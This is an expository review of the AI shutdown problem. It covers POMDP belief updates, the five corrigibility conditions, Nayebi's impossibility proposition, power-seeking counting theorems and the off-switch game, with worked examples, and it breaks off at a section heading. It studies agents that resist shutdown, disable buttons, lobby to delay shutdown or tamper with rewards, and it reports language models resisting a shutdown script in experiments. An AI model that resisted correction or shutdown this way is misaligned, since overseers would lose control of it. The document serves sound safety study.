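# Why agents with incomplete information ignore shutdown commands, and how reward design can change that

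## Decision processes with hidden information, and what obeying a shutdown command means

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when people tell it to, leaves them free to tell it, and does useful work the rest of the time. The problem took its present form in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and studied a shutdown button as a simple example of one. The button was not a proposal for real machines but a small model for specifying exactly what an agent gains or loses by accepting a correction.

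A stop button is easy to build for an ordinary program. It is harder to build for an agent that chooses whatever action has the highest expected score and can disable the button or talk people out of pressing it. Such an agent obeys a shutdown command only if it estimates that obeying will score at least as well as carrying on. That estimate depends on what the agent knows, and it may not know what people want from it, what state the world is in, or even whether anyone has really told it to stop. Missing information sometimes makes the agent ignore a command it ought to follow, but it can also be the reason the agent obeys. Telling these cases apart requires a formal account of choice under hidden information.

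### From full sight to partial sight

The account starts from a world with nothing hidden. A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent that sees the state of its world, picks an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state, over and over. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write it as four items:

- $S$, a set of states of the world;
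- $A$, a set of actions;
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R(s,a)$, the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows the current state, though the effects of its actions may be uncertain. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

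A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Ranking policies requires reducing a stream of rewards to a single number, usually the discounted sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this sum is also the total an undiscounted agent would expect if its run ended on each step with probability $1-\gamma$. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ therefore plans as if it expected its run to last ten steps, and an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ as if it expected a hundred. This probability of ending is fixed, whatever the agent does. A discount factor therefore cannot represent a shutdown command, because the probability of being shut down can depend on the agent's behaviour.

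The best achievable value of a state, $V^*(s)$, solves

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

and an optimal policy picks an action that reaches the maximum. When writers on shutdown say that an agent "has an incentive" to do something, they usually mean that the bracket is larger for that action than for the alternative.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state. The observation depends on the new state and the action just taken. The model needs three more items: a set $\Omega$ of possible observations, a function $O(s',a,o)$ for the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$, and an initial belief $b_0$, which is a probability distribution over states. Nayebi (2025) writes the full list as $\langle S, A, \Omega, T, O, R, \gamma, b_0\rangle$ in *Core Safety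 Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*.

After each step the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to each candidate state. The factor $O$ then weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

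Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east, with a goal on square 3. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west; if a wall is in the way, the agent stays put. At the start the agent is equally likely to be on any of the plain squares, so the belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east. Prediction alone gives (0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300), where the figure for square 3 combines a successful move from square 2 (0.333 × 0.9) with a failed one from square 4 (0.333 × 0.1). The agent then does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and dividing the other figures by the remaining 0.667 gives (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After another move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0,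 0.736), so the agent has a good idea of where it is even though it has seen only blank squares.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the current state, so one can treat the belief itself as the state. The agent always knows its own belief, the update rule determines which beliefs can follow each belief, and the reward for an action is an average over the states the agent might be in, $\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$. This gives a fully observed MDP whose states are probability distributions. An optimal policy for this MDP is also optimal for the original problem, but there are infinitely many beliefs and exact solutions are hard to compute.

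The agent seems to collect reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. Kaelbling and colleagues reply that the belief gives the true probabilities as long as the agent updates it with a correct model of the world. That condition matters for shutdown because an agent with an unnoticed error in its prior or its world model does the same calculation, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

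An agent in a POMDP will also give up some reward to get information. In the same paper's tiger problem, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Listening gives −1, and the agent hears a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. From even odds, one growl on the left raises the probability of a tiger on the left to 0.85, and opening the other door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl on the same side raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected reward to about +6.7. The optimal long-run policy is to listen until one side is two growls ahead, and then to open the opposite door. If listening is only 65% reliable, the required lead rises to five. A human's instruction can play the same role in a POMDP as a growl, and it is valuable to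 the agent to the extent that it could change which action looks best.

### The command, the act and the off state

The phrase "obeying a shutdown command" combines the human's request, the agent's decision whether to obey, and whether the system ends up off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives each its own variable. $H$ is the request, with $H=0$ meaning "shut down". $D_2$ is the agent's decision. $S$ (here a variable, no longer the set of states) records whether the agent and any subagents it has made are off, with $S=0$ for off. The agent's decision doesn't always determine whether the system is off. If the human pulls the plug, the agent ends up off without having decided anything. If the agent has earlier created subagents that ignore commands, it can decide to obey and the system as a whole will still be running.

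Once the variables are separate, obedience has an exact definition:

$$P^{\pi}(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$$

The definition requires that, under policy $\pi$, the system ends up off with certainty if the command is set to "shut down" from outside, which is what the "do" expresses. A weaker requirement, that the agent never stays on after a command it actually receives, holds trivially for an agent that prevents any command from arriving. The definition with "do" covers the case in which the command comes anyway. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes a similar distinction for all goal changes, including shutdown, between the signal, the agent's choice to accept or refuse it, and whether the update follows.

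The models use a simple off state. In Nayebi's version, an action called OFF leads with certainty from any state to one that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 on every step from then on. This 0 matters only in comparison with the value of carrying on. Real systems have no such simple off state. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if the command comes when it is halfway through putting up a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built first would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. The formal work mostly assumes that somebody has already specified a safe way to be off.

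### The five conditions

In the model Soares and colleagues use, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. They look for a utility function that combines the agent's normal goal with a goal of shutting down and meets five requirements.

1. Shut down when asked. A chatbot that earns reward for time spent in conversation breaks this condition if the user tells it to stop and it opens a new chat window to carry on (the example is Carey and Everitt's).
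2. Do not prevent the command. An agent in charge of a car factory, from Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, responds correctly to its button but spends part of its capacity on lobbying people to press it later.
3. Do not cause the command. An agent builds a tiny arm that presses its own button whenever a coin lands tails, tails being the outcome that its normal goal scores at zero.
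4. Build only successors that obey. An agent writes the control software for a fleet of construction machines and leaves out the shutdown routine because that saves a little time.
5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal. An agent uses up its resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked.

The agent in Holtman's factory never disobeys, so a test that only checked what happens after the button press would have passed it every time. But the agent lobbies to delay the press. Petrol cars earn a reward of 2 each before the press and −2 after it, while electric cars always earn 1. A step of normal petrol production makes ten cars and earns 20, a step that includes lobbying makes nine and earns 18, and a step of electric production earns 10. Leaving discounting aside, lobbying loses 2 per step, and each step of delay gains 10. In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied at all fifteen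 nonzero levels of lobbying power.

The conditions also conflict with one another, as Hudson shows in a gridworld, a small simulated world of tiles. The agent earns reward for reaching a target, and its path crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off to the side disables such requests. With no other rewards or penalties, the best policy is to walk straight to the target and refuse any request. Penalising refusal makes it best to detour to the button, while rewarding acceptance instead makes it best to trigger requests on purpose. Neither change produces what the designer wants, which is an agent that walks directly to the target and would accept a request on the way.

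All five conditions concern what a utility function rewards. Carey and Everitt instead define their own notion of control by what the agent does, and argue that this makes it easier to test because the tester needs no access to the agent's internals. This is an advantage with trained systems, because nobody can write down their utility function, if they have one. But an agent that behaves well in a test may still have an incentive to behave badly elsewhere.

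Not everyone accepts the whole list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the button with a shutdown request in any form. It also drops the ban on the agent causing the request, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues were concerned with a different agent, one that gets so much reward from being shut down that it deliberately does harm to get the button pressed. The ban seems worth keeping at least wherever a designer rewards the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues also see a problem with asking an agent both to keep its successors obedient and to pursue its normal goal, since they cannot say how much time and effort the agent should spend on keeping them obedient.

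### What may be hidden

The agent may not know what the human values. Modellers usually represent this with a single reward parameter $\theta$, which the human knows and the agent does not, so that the reward becomes $R(s,a,\theta)$. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot aims to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, likewise hides $\theta$ but lets the agent observe the state of the world. Combining the state of the world with $\theta$, which stays fixed, gives a standard POMDP in which the goal is hidden and the observations come from what the human says and does.

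The state of the world may also be hidden from the agent, from the human, or partly from each. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions that a robot lacking some key fact may choose a course that the human knows to be disastrous. It is at least as worrying that the human may lack facts the robot has, since a capable system may have more sensors and faster computation than the people supervising it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the human and the assistant separate private observations, and notes that almost all earlier analysis lets the human see everything. Once both sides hold private information, a POMDP for the agent alone is complete only if it treats the human's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Otherwise the model must include the human as a second player.

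Most of the literature deals with hidden goals and hidden world states, and much less of it with uncertainty about the command itself. In the model of Soares and colleagues, for example, the agent reads the button without error. In practice, an agent may be unsure whether anyone gave the command, whether it is genuine, or what it requires. Suppose that people send a shutdown command on one step in a hundred, and that the agent's receiver registers 95% of real commands but also reports a command on 5% of the steps when there is none. When the receiver reports a command, the probability that it is real is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%, so an agent that acts on its beliefs may well carry on. It could check the channel first if it had an incentive to do so. Carey and Everitt note that an agent need not have any incentive to make sure it receives the correct instruction under utility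 indifference, a well-known design that gives an agent the same utility for shutting down as it expected from continuing.

Experiments with language models provide some evidence that unclear commands matter. Thorstad recounts one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models working through a list of maths problems learned partway that requesting the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind then used a strengthened shutdown instruction and told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next task, and the resistance vanished. It also vanished when the team told models that they were being shut down to make way for a more capable system. The explanation of how to comply fills a gap in the command. A model that knows why it is being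 shut down knows more about what the human wants, so in that case the resistance may have been due as much to the human's goal being hidden as to the command being unclear.

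## Why a reward that says nothing about shutdown leads to ignored commands

An agent that maximises expected reward treats a shutdown command as one more observation. It revises its belief, works out what each action is worth under the new belief, and takes the best one. Let $b_c$ stand for its belief after the command, and $Q(b,a)$ for the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ at belief $b$ and acting optimally afterwards. The agent obeys only if

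$$\max_{a\neq\mathrm{OFF}}Q(b_c,a)\;\le\;Q(b_c,\mathrm{OFF}).$$

If the off state gives a reward of 0 forever, the right-hand side is 0, so the value of continuing after the agent hears the command must be 0 or less.

A reward function is silent about shutdown if it depends on what happens in the world but not on whether anyone has given a command or whether the agent has complied. Under a silent reward, a command can affect the inequality only by providing evidence about something the reward depends on, or by changing what happens next, for instance because a human who gets no response will cut the power. If refusing has no such consequences, the command matters only as evidence.

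### A worked example

Suppose that continuing is worth +1 if things are going well and −5 if something has gone wrong, and that the agent cannot tell which. The human has a better view, though not a perfect one, and gives the command with probability 0.9 when something has gone wrong and 0.1 when things are well. For an agent with a prior of 0.9 that things are well,

$$P(\text{well}\mid\text{command})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=0.5.$$

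Continuing is now worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so the agent obeys. With a prior of 0.99, the posterior is 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or about 0.917. Continuing is still worth +0.5, so the agent ignores the command.

The two agents have the same reward function and receive the same command from the same human. The command multiplies the odds that something is wrong by nine for both agents, but it changes an agent's decision only if its prior probability that nothing is wrong is below about 0.978. The agent with the higher prior calculates correctly. If its prior is accurate, eleven of every twelve commands are false alarms. But if things actually go wrong one time in ten, each refusal loses 2 on average.

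The prior also determines whether the agent gains from having a working button. With a prior of 0.9, the agent expects a reward of 0.4 if no command can reach it and 0.76 if it receives commands and obeys them, so it has a reason to keep the button working. With a prior of 0.99, it expects 0.94 if no command can reach it and 0.886 if the human can force it off, so it would give up as much as 0.054 in reward to disable the button.

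In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad uses the fact that commands act as evidence to reply to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In Thornley's model, an agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or make a press less likely. The theorem assumes fairly standard principles of rational preference and an agent that doesn't care about button tampering for its own sake. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed will reliably work to prevent the press. Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has yet asked the agent to do anything. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting may still drop it when told to, and a shutdown request is a credible sign that carrying on could end very badly.

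The example supports Thorstad's argument for the agent with a prior of 0.9. The agent with a prior of 0.99 would also obey if the bad outcome meant a loss of more than 11 instead of 5, and the catastrophes Thorstad has in mind would be far worse than that. But the argument works only if the agent's own reward function counts those catastrophes as losses.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

In the environments of Nayebi's Proposition 1, they do not. The proposition takes any finite POMDP with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and adds three things:

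- the OFF action described earlier, which is worth 0;
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all subsequent rewards with a constant $\bar r$, more than twice the largest ordinary reward;
- a set $C$ of catastrophic states, which humans consider terrible but to which the reward function gives a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single scalar reward, summed with discounting, can satisfy all five corrigibility conditions across the POMDPs of this kind.

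The proof treats beliefs as states and has three parts. OFF is worth 0, so the optimal agent does not switch itself off wherever continuing is worth more than 0. REWIRE is worth $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than the agent can earn without tampering, so the agent takes it whenever it can. For example, if the largest ordinary reward is 1, $\bar r$ is 3 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, tampering is worth 30 and a run without tampering is worth at most 10. For the catastrophic states, Nayebi adds a new state with a reward of $\bar r/2$ that the agent can reach only through $C$. This reward is larger than any ordinary reward, so the optimal policy passes through a catastrophic state to get it. According to Nayebi, these behaviors together violate the ban on preventing shutdown and the requirement to pursue the normal goal.

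The shutdown part of the proof nearly restates its premise. It assumes that continuing is worth more than switching off and concludes that a maximiser continues. It also contains no command. OFF is one of the available actions, and the proof does not address what the agent believes after a human has told it to stop. The argument doesn't depend on the state being hidden, since it also works for an agent that sees everything.

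The part about tampering has more content, but it depends on how one scores the step on which the agent tampers. The proof counts $\bar r$ from that step. If the old reward function still applies there, a designer can penalize REWIRE. In the numerical case, tampering is then worth 27 minus the penalty, so a penalty above 27 makes it worse than switching off at once. The proposition's conditions permit this except in the catastrophic states, where every action, including REWIRE, must have a positive reward. An agent that can reach such a state may therefore still gain by tampering there, but that follows from the faulty reward the proposition assumes. Elsewhere a penalty can work, but it must grow with $\bar r$, so no fixed penalty works across the whole class. This is a problem for a designer who doesn't know how much an agent could gain by tampering, but the cause is that missing knowledge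 rather than the use of a single reward.

The part of the proposition about catastrophe doesn't fit with the rest. Once a state with a reward of $\bar r/2$ exists, $\bar r$ is no longer more than twice the largest reward, so the proposition doesn't cover the new environment. An agent that could rewire would also prefer $\bar r$ to half of it. The construction does work in an environment without REWIRE, but there it shows only that an agent will go through a catastrophe if doing so earns more reward.

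Nayebi's own remedy is another reason to read Proposition 1 narrowly. It scores the agent on five separate utilities, including deference to the human, and adds them up with fixed weights. The sum is a scalar, and in the multi-step version the agent maximises its discounted total. If Proposition 1 excluded every scalar reward, it would exclude this remedy's reward too.

Some scalar rewards do lead to shutdown. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes a known design in which every reward is negative except that of the off state, which is 0. Such an agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but useless. A reward can also refer to the command directly. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 for continuing after a command lowers the confident agent's +0.5 to −0.5, so it obeys. But it now expects 0.886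 with a working button and 0.94 without one, so it still gains by disabling the button, like the agent in Hudson's gridworld. A single reward can easily produce obedience, but it is difficult to design one that does so without breaking one of the other conditions.

Under a reward that doesn't account for shutdown, an agent obeys a shutdown command only when continuing happens to be worth no more than being off.

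### How many reward functions favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, fix an environment and vary the reward. They say a statement holds for "most reward functions" if, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its values among the states support the statement as oppose it.

Suppose an agent can enter the off state or go to any of three other states and stay there. The four states have different rewards, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Shutdown is best only when the off state has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the possible arrangements of rewards among the states. With 999 other states, it happens in one arrangement out of a thousand. The general theorem also relies on rearranging rewards. If an arrangement makes it best to end up in the off state, swapping that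 state's reward with that of another state where the agent could stay makes it best to end up elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its scoring. Being caught by a ghost leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's real score.

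The paper also defines a state's power, roughly as the best future reward achievable from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one example, the action that leads to a power of 3/4 rather than 2/3 is optimal with a probability of only 1/3.

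These theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and the shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the optimality requirement with a weaker one, that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice. In a toy example, a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks option A for 1 and option B for anything else, so it picks B for five of the six numbers. The theorem does not cover a rule that picks A for every number.

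None of these models includes a human who gives commands. They measure how often continuing is better than being off before a command arrives, and in some of those cases a command could still make being off the better option. But an agent that can observe everything its reward depends on would learn nothing relevant from the command.

### From random rewards to trained agents

Developers do not choose reward functions at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent that learns its goal in training. Many different reward functions would favor exactly what the agent learned to do in the states it visited, and Krakovna and Kramar call these the training-compatible goals. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were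 both training-compatible. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent is in a state it has never visited, where one action leads to an off state and no sequence of actions leads back to any state from training. Rewards in unvisited states did not affect its behaviour in training, so swapping two of them turns one compatible goal into another. We can therefore start with a goal under which shutdown is best and swap the off state's reward with that of a state the agent could keep returning to.

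The agent receives the off state's reward once. If it can reach another state on the third step and stay there, then with $\gamma=0.9$ it receives 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 + …, or 8.1 times that state's reward. Shutdown can be best only if the off state's reward is at least 8.1 times as large as the other state's. Swapping the two rewards gives the larger one to the state where the agent can stay, so the agent avoids shutdown. If there are $n$ such states, every goal that makes shutdown best has $n$ counterparts that make avoiding it best, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals. With nine states, that is 90%.

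Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, training selects that goal at random from those compatible with training, there are finitely many states and actions, no reward is negative, $\gamma$ is high, and the training states cannot be reached from the new situation. Several of these assumptions can be challenged, as can the corresponding ones in Turner's theorem.

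In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes the assumption of random selection. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake will not steal it, even if they have never seen one before and could do many other bad things with it. They have learned about theft in general. Trained models also learn general features of situations, so a goal that opposes theft in a new case is more likely than one that favours it. The same may hold for shutdown requests.

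Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related point against Turner and colleagues. In an environment with eight states, an agent that values the off state at 3 and the others at 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 favours shutdown. Reassigning these values among the states usually changes that. Shutdown is the only best choice in about 19% of the arrangements if the agent maximises its long-run average. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the other arrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Similarly, a person who helps an old lady across the street was probably never close to being someone who would rob her.

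Turner and colleagues had already granted part of this, noting that designers try to specify good rewards and that some arrangements may be likelier than others. But they suspect that ones without bad incentives may still be hard to find. The maths-problem experiment by Schlatter and colleagues partly supports each side. Thorstad reports that asking models to comply with shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, which would be odd if training had left their response to such requests to chance. In Grok 4, resistance remained at 72%, and it fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else. Models carry over something relevant from training, but not reliably. The fraction $n/(n+1)$ is therefore a poor estimate of the probability that a real model resists, because it describes an agent whose training taught it nothing relevant to shutdown. Thorstad accepts that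 training models on many shutdown requests could make them safer. Such training would also undermine the swap argument, because the models would already have visited the states involved.

Small changes to an agent's environment are less of a threat to shutdown than a completely new situation. Gunter and colleagues consider an environment in which every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a safe off state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps, provided it doesn't "play dead", which means going to a state that closely resembles the off state but that the agent can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, and it can produce a policy that never shuts down.

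The assumption that **rewards are never negative** affects the result because the agent receives the off state's reward only once. Suppose every reward is below 0 and shutdown is the only way to end the run. Continuing then adds a negative reward at every step, while shutting down adds only one, so for $\gamma$ close enough to 1 every reward function favours shutdown. The finding that most reward functions favour staying on therefore depends partly on this assumption.

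Thorstad replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each corresponding to something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can use this to fix the problem easily, or a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, and the argument cannot treat every rearrangement of rewards as equally relevant. The second answer seems right, and it weakens the counting argument considerably. It also suggests a better reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, namely that goals usually concern what happens in the outside world, which an agent can no longer influence once it is off.

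In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad points out that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, since those may include respecting human preferences. An agent with that goal doesn't have a reward that says nothing about shutdown. The objection therefore questions how often agents will have such rewards, not the conclusion about what those rewards lead to. In another paper, Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity, which matters for arguments about catastrophe but not for whether an agent obeys a command.

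In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues, without counting reward functions, that an agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown. The argument starts from an agent with a settled goal that takes time to achieve. Shutting the agent down too early makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whatever the goal is and however many other goals the agent might have had. Clark uses this to answer the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires give no better than even odds that an agent will act to promote its own survival. The answer works because it concerns a particular agent rather than a random one, but Clark concedes that it gives only the direction of the incentive and not its size.

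*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similarly qualified conclusion using decision trees, which avoid the assumption that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. If one option leaves open everything that another does, an agent with any goal does at least as well by choosing the first. Tarsney also proves that power cannot be used to rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations we cannot use it to predict what the agent will do without knowing its goal. The prediction that agents will pursue power is stronger for those with a good chance of attaining near-absolute power.

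Clark calls an agent "settled" when it doubts neither its goal nor its ability to pursue it, and so doesn't expect being overruled to correct a mistake. In terms of the obedience inequality, the command gives the agent no reason to lower its estimate of the value of continuing. Clark accepts that the incentive can reverse when an agent is unsure of its goal, because a command to stop may then be evidence of what the goal is.

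## Uncertainty about the goal as a reason to obey

*The Off-Switch Game* proves a theorem based on the idea that a command to stop can be evidence of the goal. The game belongs to a family called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or assistance games, in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, so their goals can't conflict, but only the human knows what the payoff depends on.

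### The game and its theorem

The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is $U$. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, which gives both players $U$;
- switch itself off, which gives both players 0;
- defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the robot go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

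A rational human allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise stops it. Deferring therefore gives the larger of $U$ and 0 in every case, and the robot expects $E[\max(U,0)]$ from it. If the robot decides alone, it has only the average to go on, and the best it can expect is $\max(E[U],0)$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, its average cannot be less than $E[U]$ or less than 0. So

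$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)]-\max(E[U],0)\;\ge\;0,$$

where $\Delta$ is the robot's incentive to defer. The incentive is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ might be positive and might be negative.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob could book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The gain of 8 is the expected loss that Alice's veto prevents (0.4 × 20). If Rob is more confident that the hotel suits Alice, with a range from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5.

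The theorem requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If the switch went off at random, deferring would give a mixture of $U$ and 0, which is never better than the best the robot could do alone. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is unsure of its reward function can use the average reward, because it can't learn more about the reward from what it observes. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more about the reward from the human's decision.

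The reward here is the human's own utility, so any command from a rational human is evidence about it. Under the silent rewards of the previous section, a command was evidence only about whatever the designer had happened to reward.

### When the human makes mistakes

A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by deferring to a rational human, and loses by deferring to one who might choose wrongly. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game to the probability that the action is good and the probability that the human chooses correctly. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot does best to defer exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the robot's best guess.

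The original paper also has a formula for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The last term is the loss that overruling would cause if it happened at random. The term before it is the benefit of having the human's decisions depend on $U$, and it is zero if they don't.

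Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief about $U$. Their human picks the better option with some probability and otherwise picks the worse one. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ the average gain if it is good and $L$ the average loss if it is bad. Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the probability that the human stops a good action, and $\varepsilon_-$ the probability that the human allows a bad one. Acting at once is better than deferring when

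$$p\,\varepsilon_+\,G\;>\;(1-p)(1-\varepsilon_-)\,L.$$

The left side is the expected cost of wrong vetoes, and the right side is the expected loss that correct vetoes prevent. (The condition has misprints in the paper; this version follows from the proof.)

Neth applies the same reasoning to the hotel, assuming a fixed probability that Alice's answer is misleading. When the range is −10 to 90, Rob does better to book without asking once that probability exceeds about 1.2%. The table adds the threshold for the less confident Rob and a third case in which Rob is almost certain.

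| Rob's belief about the hotel's value | Book at once | Ask a rational Alice | Gain from asking | Error rate above which Rob books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

Rob can be right to ask Alice even if the answers he gets are wrong more than 1.2% of the time. They easily could be, since he may mishear her, and she may be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. The 1.2% threshold assumes that she is as likely to be wrong about a hotel she would love as about one she barely cares for, but people choose wrongly more often when little is at stake. The original paper models this with $\pi(U)=1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta=2$, Alice wrongly rejects a hotel worth 2 to her 27% of the time, but one worth 10 less than 1% of the time.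 In the second row of the table, she would answer wrongly about 2.8% of the time, more than twice the threshold. Her mistakes would lower the average value of asking by only 0.06, to 40.44, so Rob would still ask.

Wängberg and colleagues' condition gives the wrong answer in this case because it multiplies Alice's average error rate by the average stakes. The resulting value of asking is 39.8, which implies that Rob should book. The condition is exact only if the stakes don't affect how often the human errs. That is plausible for errors caused by a noisy connection, but much less so for errors of judgement.

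Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, raise another objection to Wängberg's model, that a human who sometimes minimises their own utility is unrealistic. They also point out that people can look irrational without making any mistake. Someone who has to choose between two options they cannot rank may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes every pair has a ranking will treat this as noise, and so have less reason to defer to that person. They propose letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

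If Alice's answers are sometimes misleading, letting her decide can also be worth less to Rob than hearing her answer and then deciding himself. Suppose 2% of her answers are misleading and Rob's range is −10 to 90. Letting her decide is worth 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. An agent can therefore be willing to listen to a command and still ignore it, like the agent with a prior of 0.99 in the previous section.

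Neth concludes that the designer's original problem returns in another form. In the off-switch game, nobody had to write down the correct reward function, which was its appeal, because the robot would defer anyway. But if answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its prior over human preferences, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

Neth also doubts that real agents will always value learning. The theorem resembles the statistician I. J. Good's result that free information never lowers expected utility, which applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to update by Bayes' rule. But exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have good reason to refuse information. These points rule out a guarantee that agents will always defer, but they are little help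 in estimating how often an agent would fail to defer. Neth replies that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action were irreversible.

### When asking has a cost

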